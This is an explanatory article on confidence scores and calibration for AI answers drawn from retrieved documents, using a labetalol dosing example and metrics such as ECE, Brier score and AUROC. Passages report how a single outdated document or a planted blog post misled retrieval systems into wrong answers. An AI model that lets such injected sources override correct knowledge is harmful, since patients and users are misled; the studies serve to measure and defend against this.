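# Confidence indicators for AI answers drawn from retrieved documents in medicine, law and education

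## What a confidence indicator on a retrieved answer is

A confidence indicator is any sign that an AI system gives with an answer to show the user how likely the answer is to be right. It can be a percentage, a label such as "high confidence", a colour, a hedge in the wording, or a mark on the sentences supported by evidence. It is usually based on a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that the system computes whether or not anyone sees it.

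Many systems answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They fetch passages from a document collection or the web and give them to a language model with the question. The model then writes an answer, usually with links. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, work this way, as do many of the tools that doctors, lawyers and students use. Retrieval makes a confidence indicator easier to build, because the answer can be checked against the documents, but it also adds steps where the answer can go wrong.

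### From question to cited answer

Suppose a doctor asks such a system for the starting oral dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure that comes as tablets and as an injection. Bryant Ranch Prepack's *Labetalol HCl Tablets* (2026), a US drug label, gives a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily, which the doctor can raise every two or three days. But the system has to find that page before it can use it.

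Builders usually split the documents into passages beforehand and run each one through an encoder, a program that turns text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system encodes the doctor's question too and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. It then ranks these passages and puts the top few into the model's input, and the model writes an answer and attaches links to it. Because the search measures only how close the subjects are, no step in this basic design tests whether a passage applies to the doctor's patient.

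So the search can miss the label entirely. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts inspect every stage of a typical medical RAG system on 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages per question contained anything needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions none of them did. The share of responses from GPT-4o, now an old model, that the experts rated factual fell from 68% without these passages to 62% with them. Better searching and filtering undid much of the harm in later tests, but the two strongest models still did no better with retrieval than without it.

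*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieving more passages made the right one more likely to reach the model, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined. The search can also find the right passage without it fitting into the model's limited input space, which the paper counts as a separate failure.

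A system can also retrieve a page that was once correct but is now outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly unaided and added a single outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model lost 37%. In a stress test with GPT-5.5, a stronger model, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Giving the models the relevant dates helped only a little. But when they spelled out when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases.

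Two current documents can also contradict each other, as the real prescribing information for labetalol shows. For an 80-year-old patient, the US label keeps the usual starting dose of 100 mg twice daily. Viatris' *Labetalol 100 mg Film-coated Tablets* (2026), the official UK product information, gives 50 mg twice daily for the elderly and specifies 14 days between dose increases for adults. A system that retrieves both documents must choose between them or report the disagreement, and the right choice depends on where the patient lives, which the doctor did not include in the question. Such conflicts can lead to a wrong answer even when the search finds the right document. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a case in which the search tools retrieved the correct guideline but the model still answered wrongly, probably because a web search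 had added documents that disagreed with it.

Finally, the model may misread a good page. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for labetalol injection gives a "recommended initial dose" of 200 mg for tablets, but this applies to hospital patients who are coming off the injection. The passage otherwise fits the doctor's question (right drug, tablets, the words "initial dose"), so a search by similarity may well rank it high. If the model omits the condition, a clinic patient starts on double the proper dose, and the answer still links to Pfizer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists both misinterpretation and failure to abstain as error types. In its example of failure to abstain, a user asks how much a company raised in December 2018, and the model answers that the company raised nothing, although the documents do not cover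 fundraising.

Even the links can be unreliable. In the study by Kim and colleagues, fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant to the question, and 11% of GPT-4o's references matched no retrieved passage.

### Truth, support and the reliability of the source

A green tick beside "100 mg twice daily" might mean that the dose is right, that the linked page supports it, or only that the page comes from a respectable publisher. Users will rarely know which, and the builder may well not have decided.

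Support has the clearest definition. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". The reader may make some inferences. For example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though the paragraph never states his age at the time. By design, the test does not cover whether the passage is true or its publisher is trustworthy.

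Each of these can hold while the other two fail. In an invented example where only truth holds, the system correctly answers "100 mg twice daily" but links to an anonymous forum thread about labetalol and tingling scalps, which gives no dose and so doesn't support the answer.

An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, a podcast host at the BBC, published a blog post claiming to have won a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that he had invented. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the win. The New York Times reported this in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*.

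The 200 mg answer links to a reliable source, Pfizer, but the dose is wrong for a clinic patient, and the passage, read with its condition, does not support it. The Miami Herald article describes the same problem with a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. Google answered that there was no record of his induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as an inductee.

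AI answers are often correct without being fully supported by the sources they cite. At the newspaper's request, Oumi, an AI start-up, put the questions of SimpleQA, a public set of factual questions with known answers, to Google's search engine. In early 2026, 91% of the overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the text they linked to. These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. Oumi judged correctness on the one fact in the question but support on every claim in the overview, so one unsupported remark could make an otherwise well-sourced answer fail. It also compared the claims only with the text fragments that the links pointed to, and it markets the technology behind the checking model it used. Google objects that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Still, the gap is wide, and there is a similar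 problem in medicine. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the cited sources failed to support about 30% of the statements that GPT-4o made with web search.

The reliability of sources needs to be measured separately, and few services do this. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, asked five experts to review a system's answers about Iceland and the European Union before the service opened to the public. In 65 of 187 reviewed answers from web search, the experts flagged at least one cited source, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. When the system drew on a vetted archive, they flagged sources far less often, and only for their age. The fluency of a web answer and its fit to the question did not indicate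 whether its sources were sound.

An answer that a reliable source supports is usually true. The dose for the 80-year-old in Britain is an exception, because the official label that supports 100 mg twice daily is from the wrong country. An answer can also be correct when its link to the evidence is weak. Kim and colleagues found that 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements were factual when it cited a relevant passage, and 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. A mark for relevant citations would therefore have given users almost no information about whether a statement was true. The same mark would have been more informative for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, whose figures were 94.0% and 85.3%.

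### Calibration and discrimination

Once the builder has picked a claim, the score for it can be good or bad in two different ways. Calibration is agreement between scores and outcomes: of the answers that the system scores at 80%, about 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. (The formulas come with the measurement of correctness.)

Suppose it rains on three days in ten in a town, and a forecaster there gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. But the forecasts can't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The constant 30% is the base rate, the frequency of the event over all cases.

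If Google printed "91% likely to be right" under every overview, the label would be calibrated on Oumi's questions. But it would not have helped Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview's answer, directly above a news story about the death, was that there were no credible reports of it. That wrong answer would have carried the same 91% as the right ones. Google's actual fine print, "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", is good advice, but like a base-rate forecast, it is the same under every answer.

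The opposite fault, ranking the days correctly but giving the wrong probabilities, is easier to correct. Suppose another forecaster says 90% before every wet day and 80% before every dry one. The probabilities are badly wrong, but the ranking is perfect, and anyone with a year of records could work out that 90% means rain and 80% means no rain. Records can't fix the forecasts of someone who always says 30%, because those forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

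A score is also calibrated only for the type of question and the claim on which someone checked it. The 91% comes from trivia questions, so it is no guide to answers about drug doses. It also covers only whether the answers were right, not whether the links supported them. Oumi found that less than half that share of answers were both right and supported by their links.

### Trust and reliance

Even a good score has to reach a person and change what that person does. Trust is a doctor's belief that the system tends to be right. Reliance is what the doctor does with an answer, such as prescribing from it or checking the drug label first. People often use the two words interchangeably, but a doctor who thinks little of the system may copy its dose anyway at the end of a long shift, and one who admires it may check every dose because the hospital insists. Reliance is what affects patients. Over-reliance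 means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones.

Fluent text with links encourages both trust and reliance, because it looks like the work of someone who has read the sources and it saves the reader from reading them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated answers with one or five citations as more trustworthy than answers with none, but rated five no higher than one. Random citations lowered the ratings, so readers do take some account of what a link contains. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected users' choices between rival search chatbots, found that they favoured responses with more references. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which sources beside AI responses made people more confident in their own answers. These findings concern attitudes and preferences, and don't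 show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer.

Interviews with family doctors come closer to showing what doctors actually do. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a Dutch doctor describes checking an answer by gut feeling: "It looks right. I can use this one." Others feel more secure after looking at which sources the system cites and how reliable they are. This is sensible, but it checks only who published the source. The 200 mg answer would pass because its link does lead to Pfizer, and only a doctor who read far enough into the passage to reach its condition would catch the mistake.

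Building an indicator that caught it would take several steps, each depending on the one before. The builder first has to define a right answer, including whether 100 mg is right for an 80-year-old when nobody has named the country, and measure how often the system gives one. The next step is to collect signals, such as whether the retrieved passages contain a dose for this kind of patient and whether the model gives the same dose when asked again. The builder combines these into one calibrated score and sets a threshold below which the system declines to answer or refers the doctor to a pharmacist. The builder then chooses how to display the result and runs trials with real users to see whether the display leads them to accept more right doses and fewer wrong ones. Finally, the builder has to adapt the indicator to the field, since a patient at home, a lawyer with a filing deadline and a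 student with an essay due differ in what they can check and what they stand to lose.

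## Defining a correct answer and measuring calibration

Someone has to grade a system's past answers before its builder can label an answer about the drug labetalol "95% likely to be right". Measuring calibration means comparing the system's confidence scores with the graders' verdicts of right or wrong. Those verdicts depend on choices that people make before they measure anything.

### Whole answers, single claims and omissions

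Suppose the system tells a doctor in Ohio to start a drug at 100 mg twice daily and wait 14 days before raising the dose. The starting dose is right for the United States, but the 14-day wait comes from the British product information. A grader who scores each claim separately would pass the starting dose and fail the wait, while a grader who scores the whole answer would have to fail it unless only the starting dose counts.

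Measuring confidence per claim gives a very different number from measuring it for the whole answer. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Real errors tend to cluster, because one wrong page can cause errors in several claims, so the true figure would usually be higher. A reader who sees "95%" above a long answer may well not realize that it is an average over sentences.

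A correct conclusion can also come from faulty reasoning. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, describes a model that reached the right final value after making up several things. A doctor who needs only the number might accept that answer, but a student learning the method should not.

Grading each claim separately suits confidence marks on individual sentences, but it misses omissions. The 200 mg answer drawn from Pfizer's label was dangerous because it left out a condition, and there is no claim to grade when a condition is missing. Omissions are common. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports that, across 30 models, the rate of omitted decisions during the diagnostic work-up was 33.4%, against 0.3% for wrong decisions. At the staging step, however, GPT-5.1 had a decision-error rate of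 29.4%, so a grading scheme has to count both omissions and wrong decisions.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm of omissions on a separate scale from 0 to 4. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes the harm of doing nothing in its answer key, for which 29 physicians made 12,747 judgements about whether particular actions would help or harm the patient in a case.

Partly right answers need a rule too, because the usual measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong. A builder might count an answer as right if it contains everything that experts marked as essential and nothing that could cause harm. This rule is best set before grading, because relaxing it afterwards raises accuracy and can easily make an overconfident score look calibrated. Refusals are best counted separately, since declining is the correct response when the documents contain no answer.

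### Exact match, experts and model judges

The least expensive way to grade answers is to have a program compare each one with a reference answer. Exact match requires the same words, which works for a date or a multiple-choice letter but marks "100 mg b.d." wrong if the reference says "100 mg twice daily", which means the same thing. Many researchers have instead used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order and scores the match from 0 to 1. They count an answer as right if its score passes a threshold such as 0.3.

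In this invented example, ROUGE-L accepts a doubled dose and rejects the correct one. The reference answer is "100 mg twice daily". The wrong answer "200 mg twice daily" shares three of the reference's four words and scores 0.75. The right answer "The usual starting dose is one tablet of 100 mg, morning and evening" shares only two and scores 0.24.

Experts judge answers by meaning, but they disagree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), three medical students reviewing answers about hospital records had a kappa of only 0.287. One was a first-year student, which may explain some of the disagreement.

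A written rubric helps graders agree. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had language models grade how much details of a medical consultation mattered. Agreement between two models, measured by kappa, was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with one, but the second figure came from a different pair of models, so the rubric may not account for the whole increase.

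The third option is to have a model compare the answer with the reference and judge whether it is correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, collected four human verdicts on each of 450 answers and found that model judges agreed with people more closely than word overlap did.

Judges are weak on omissions, however. Fox and colleagues gave eight judge designs pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a planted fault, and counted how often the judge scored the faulty note lower. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the instructions did not help much. Making the judge list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped more, but the better of two methods still caught only 36.9% of the faulty notes,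 with false alarms on 6.2% of the good ones. Judges of retrieved answers probably have the same weakness, and they too can be given a list of what a complete answer must contain.

A judge can also be too strict or too lenient. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three models to grade ten others, and the jury was harsher than the expert panels. After the researchers adjusted its scores to match 300 expert scores, the difference between the best and worst models shrank from 29% to 13%. It therefore seems sensible for experts to grade a few hundred answers and for a judge adjusted to match them to grade the rest.

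### How the grading method can decide which score looks best

AUROC is the common measure of how well a confidence method separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods on four models and four sets of questions. When they changed only the correctness measure, trying seven in all, the ranking of the methods changed.

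*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares six methods on a small Mistral model's answers to questions that people had typed into Google. When ROUGE-L graded the answers, the best method was effective rank, a statistic computed from the model's internal activity, with an AUROC of 0.925. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ, came fourth with 0.836. When a GPT model graded the answers instead, semantic entropy came first with 0.729, and effective rank fell to 0.678. Perplexity, which is computed from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, fell from 0.852 to 0.584, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

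The judge's ranking is the more believable one. Three people checked 200 of the answers, and only 40% of those that ROUGE-L had marked wrong really were wrong, against 74% for the judge. (The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so ordinary error rates would be lower.)

Answer length causes much of the trouble. One simple confidence method multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so long answers look uncertain. ROUGE-L also penalises long answers, as the tablet example shows, so a method that mostly measures length will appear to detect errors. Santilli and colleagues tested this by using answer length as a confidence score. It competed well under word-overlap grading but came last under model judges. Random grading errors would do less damage, because they pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but tend not to change how the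 methods rank.

Researchers can therefore pick a grader that flatters their method. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Perplexity ranked among the top three methods on 12.5% of the question sets when they averaged over several judges, and on 44.4% when they chose the measure that suited it best. They recommend averaging, and found that using four judges roughly halved the random variation in the results. It also makes sense not to use a model as a judge if it writes the answers or helps to compute their scores, since a model that misreads a drug label when answering may misread it again when judging.

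### Test questions that resemble real ones

Measured calibration depends as much on the questions as on the grading. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that many large benchmarks consist of fairly simple tasks unlike the ones people bring to these systems. The format of a question can also change the result, and doctors don't ask multiple-choice questions. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, took confidence from the probabilities that models gave to their answers. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points. When they removed the options and had a smaller group of models write free answers, the gap was 54 points. Hedges in the models' wording were then a better guide to accuracy than the probabilities.

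*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that models' advice on whether a patient should manage at home or come in also changed with superficial differences in how the patient presented the problem.

The safest test questions come from the system's own log, with spelling mistakes and missing details left in, and are run against the same document collection. Some will omit the patient's country, and others will have no answer in the documents. A test that excludes such questions will overstate the accuracy users can expect.

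### Four measures on 200 answers

Take an invented test of 200 graded answers to which the system gave only three different scores.

| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 5 points |

Of the 200 answers, 140 (70%) are correct. In the formulas below, *N* is the number of answers, and group *b* contains $n_b$ answers with an average score of $c_b$ and an accuracy of $a_b$. Overall accuracy is $\bar{a}$.

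A **reliability diagram** plots each group as a point, with its average score on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical one:

$$\left(c_b,\ a_b\right), \qquad a_b = \frac{\text{right answers in group } b}{n_b}$$

If a system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points (confidence, accuracy) are (0.95, 0.80), (0.80, 0.70) and (0.50, 0.45). All three lie below the diagonal, so the system is overconfident at each level, with the largest gap, 0.15, at the highest confidence.

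**Expected calibration error** (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

The three groups contribute 0.5 × 0.15, 0.3 × 0.10 and 0.2 × 0.05, which add up to 0.115, so the scores are off by 11.5 percentage points on average.

The **Brier score** works on single answers. It is the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

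$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better. A right answer with a score of 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident mistakes raise the sum the most. The sum here is 41.45, and dividing it by 200 gives 0.207.

When all answers in a group have the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

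Reliability, 0.015 here, is the penalty for miscalibration, so despite the name, a higher value is worse. Resolution, 0.0175, is the credit for sorting answers into groups whose accuracy differs. Uncertainty, 0.21, depends only on how often the system is right. Sorting answers perfectly into right and wrong would give a resolution of 0.21, so these scores achieve about a twelfth of the maximum resolution.

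**AUROC** measures discrimination alone, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_i = s_j), \quad i \text{ right},\ j \text{ wrong}$$

Pairing each of the 140 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones gives 8,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 4,124 of them, and the two tie in 2,752. Adding half the ties gives 5,500, and 5,500 / 8,400 is 0.655.

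Now relabel the three groups 80%, 70% and 45%, their actual accuracies. ECE falls to 0. The Brier score falls to 0.1925, because the reliability penalty disappears and the other two parts stay the same. AUROC remains 0.655, since the order of the answers has not changed. The relabelled score is honest, but no better at finding the wrong answers. (The zero is also too good to be true, because the new labels come from the same answers that they are being tested on. Proper methods of correction need fresh ones.)

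If 70% of answers are correct, giving every answer a score of 70% would produce an ECE of 0, but a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.5. ECE alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a score. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE in highly accurate systems.

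The measures often give conflicting results in real tests. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), two confidence methods had almost the same AUROC, 0.846 and 0.844, but their ECEs were 0.347 and 0.134. A third method ranked answers slightly worse than chance but had a lower ECE than the first. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on medical questions and found that the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, was the best at ranking its own answers but among the worst calibrated.

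Relabelling fixes only calibration, so a builder should look at AUROC first when choosing a signal, and check ECE and the reliability diagram before showing anyone a percentage.

### How many graded answers a "95% sure" label needs

The 80% accuracy in the top group is itself only an estimate. Another 100 answers from the same system might include 76 right ones, or 85. The Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies compatible with an observed share $\hat{p}$ of *n* answers:

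$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *z* = 1.96, the usual choice for 95% confidence, 80 correct answers out of 100 give a Wilson interval of about 71% to 87%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this interval, or a Bayesian one, over the simpler textbook formula, which gives ranges that are too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data.

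The test shows that the 95% label is too high, but not that 80% is correct. In the bottom group, 18 of 40 answers were right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 31% to 60%, so the original score of 50% may have been accurate.

To support a label of "95% sure", the builder needs a much narrower range. Even 95 right answers out of 100 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 89%, more than twice the error rate that the label promises. For a margin of *m* either side, the number of answers needed is roughly

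$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{m^2}$$

A margin of two points either side requires about 460 graded answers with a score of 95%, and a margin of one point requires about 1,800. If half of all answers get that score, as in the invented test, the builder must grade about 920 answers to get 460. At five minutes each, this takes an expert about 77 hours.

A more modest aim is to show that accuracy is at least 95%. The smallest sample that can show this is 59 answers, all correct, because a system that was right 95% of the time would get 59 in a row right in fewer than one in twenty attempts. But a system only slightly better than 95% will usually make at least one mistake in 59 answers. If 97% of the sampled answers are correct, it takes about 460 answers to rule out a true accuracy of 95%.

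These figures assume that the answers are independent. Twenty questions about one outdated guideline are closer to one observation than to twenty, since the same page can make every answer wrong. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring such clusters makes the intervals too narrow. The precision of the figures therefore depends on the number of separate documents and topics in the test as well as the number of questions.

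### Bins, specialties and languages

Most systems give many scores, and the tester has to group them into bins, such as 70% to 80%, before computing ECE. The choice of bins can change the result. Suppose 100 answers have a score of 72% and 60 of them are right, while another 100 have a score of 78% and 90 are right. In a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so ECE is 0, but if each group has its own bin, ECE is 0.12.

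Narrower bins each contain fewer answers, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that binned ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. If the relabelled scores in the 200-answer test were exactly right, a fresh test of the same size would still show an ECE of about 0.04 on average. A builder who reports 0.04 on 200 answers may therefore have nothing to fix. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this kind of bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of answers.

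Bin edges also matter because many scores can fall exactly on them: Terranova and colleagues found that models asked for a percentage favour multiples of five. One remedy is to give each common score its own bin, as in the table above. Another is to use bins with equal numbers of answers instead of equal widths. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next.

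*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that cautious users also look at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, because an average can hide it. In the invented test, this gap is 15 points and occurs in the answers that users would trust most. But one sparse bin can easily distort the maximum. For one method in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, the maximum error was 0.51 with a spread of 0.25, while the ECE was 0.134 with a spread of 0.01.

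No choice of bins will reveal errors that cancel out between groups of users. For example, the 100 answers relabelled 80% could include 50 on cardiology, of which 46 are right, and 50 on paediatrics, of which 34 are right. The label would match the overall accuracy exactly, but it would be 12 points too low for cardiology and 12 points too high for paediatrics.

The remedy is to require calibration within each group as well as overall. This requirement is called multicalibration when the groups can overlap, as elderly patients and heart patients do. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the ECE of the worst group as well as an overall figure, because a small group can be badly calibrated and hardly affect the overall figure.

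Such cancelling is common. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested 12 models on four sets of questions, one of them medical. They trained a program to find types of question on which a model was consistently overconfident or underconfident, without telling it what types to look for. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and question set, the worst type had a calibration error at least 6 points above the overall error, and on average it made up 41% of the test. These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the exact figures may not carry over to products. But a builder can't assume that poor calibration affects only a small minority of users.

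Calibration is worth checking by specialty and by language. Testoni and Calixto found that both calibration and discrimination varied across 11 medical specialties. In paediatrics, the most accurate model (about 89%) was worse calibrated than another with about 85% accuracy. Terranova and colleagues compared seven languages and found that calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in English, compared with 18% in Mandarin. A hospital with Mandarin-speaking patients would want the current figure for its own system.

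The obstacle is again the number of graded answers needed. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports error rates by specialty for questions on which every model in a set gave the same answer. Cardiology had 42 such questions and an error rate of 14.3%, which is compatible with a true rate between 7% and 28%. Checking a 95% label to within two points in ten specialties would take 4,600 graded answers with that label. Few builders will pay for that, so most will have to check the groups where a wrong label would do the most harm, and use a vaguer label, or none, where they lack the data. For labetalol, patients over 65 outside the United States would be a good group to start with, because official drug labels give different doses for them.

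### Errors in the verdicts themselves

Grading errors limit how accurately any test can measure calibration. Suppose that 95% of the answers labeled 95% confident are correct, but graders reverse one verdict in ten at random. They will pass 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so the observed accuracy will be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, and the label will look overconfident by 9 points.

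Discrimination suffers as well. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that reversing a share *p* of the verdicts at random changes AUROC to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1 - 2p) + p$$

This is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. If one verdict in ten is wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 drops to 0.74, and the invented test's 0.655 drops to about 0.62.

If the builder knows how often the grader errs, a correction is possible. Let the grader pass a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The true accuracy is then

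$$a = \frac{a_{\text{observed}} - f}{t - f}$$

If a judge accepts 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a measured accuracy of 80% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 74%. *Med-HEAL* corrects for this kind of error, using human reviews to estimate its model judge's error rates. The correction assumes that these rates are the same for all answers. That is doubtful for confident answers, because their mistakes may be the most plausible and the hardest to catch.

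The reference answers can be wrong too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from public test sets and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with the recorded consultation. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people re-examine cases in which a model and the original human label disagreed about whether a summary contained invented information. When shown the model's reasons and the passage it cited, the reviewers frequently agreed with its judgment. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, although fluent explanations may also have persuaded the reviewers.

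Rechecking only disputed cases also misses the mistakes that the model and the first grader share. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong is worse, since it can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it. A second expert should therefore regrade a random sample of all the answers, without seeing the system's score or the first verdict.

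## Signals from the retrieved evidence

Once experts have graded a few hundred answers, the builder can look for signals, which are measurements that differed between right and wrong answers in the graded set and that the system can make on every new answer. The retrieved passages are a good place to start because the system can examine them before the model starts writing.

### Similarity scores

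Each retrieved passage comes with a score for how similar it is to the question, but a high score does not necessarily justify confidence in the answer. Popular toolkits treat the score somewhat like a measure of confidence when they drop every passage below a fixed score, as Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) point out in *The Magnitude Mirage*.

But similarity measures whether a passage is on topic, and a false passage can be on topic. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) gives the example of two sentences, one stating that a town had 1,200 residents in 2010 and the other 1,400. An encoder turns them into very similar lists of numbers, so a question about the town's population will be about equally close to both. If the query is itself a statement, the search favours passages that agree with it. In the paper's test on sentences from before and after real Wikipedia edits, similarity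 ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2% of statements. A doctor who asks why labetalol starts at 200 mg will therefore probably get pages that mention 200 mg.

Holdcroft and colleagues used 11 retrieval methods and 28 sets of questions to test whether the top score shows that a search found at least one relevant document. The score had an AUROC of up to 0.75 when matching the subject was enough, but only 0.52 to 0.61 on questions that needed logical reasoning, where 0.5 is chance.

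The gap between the top score and the 25th was more informative than the top score alone, because a relevant document tends to score well above the rest, while the results of a failed search all have similar scores. On the reasoning questions, a system that answered everything was right 63.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65.8% when it answered only the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, and to 74.1% when it answered only the tenth with the largest gaps. The gap takes almost no extra computation, so a builder may as well include it, but it isn't reliable enough to be an indicator's only signal.

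Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, tried to get a guarantee from retrieval scores using conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled past cases. Using questions with known source documents, they chose a threshold that 90% of the correct passages passed. They then removed every passage below it and had a Llama model answer from the rest.

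This raised the share of answers accepted by a model judge on some of the 13 question sets and lowered it on others. The largest gain was from 53.0% to 59.5%. The share fell from 78.4% to 69.2% on questions about product manuals, and by 10 and 16 points on two sets of financial questions.

The threshold was set using only correct passages that the search had ranked in the top ten, and the guarantee requires new passages to resemble them. On the financial questions, the search often ranked no correct passage in the top ten, so the filter had no correct passage to keep. Geissler and colleagues suggest checking the guarantee by counting the questions that keep at least one passage. About 90% should if the guarantee holds, but only 61% did on the worst financial set.

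Even when the guarantee holds, most of the passages the filter keeps can be wrong. The guarantee covers the share of correct passages that the filter keeps, although one formula in the paper gives it as the share of kept passages that are correct. Suppose a search returns 20 correct passages and 80 wrong ones. A filter that keeps 18 of the correct ones meets the 90% target even if it also keeps 40 wrong ones, and then only 31% of the passages given to the model are correct.

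### Sufficient context

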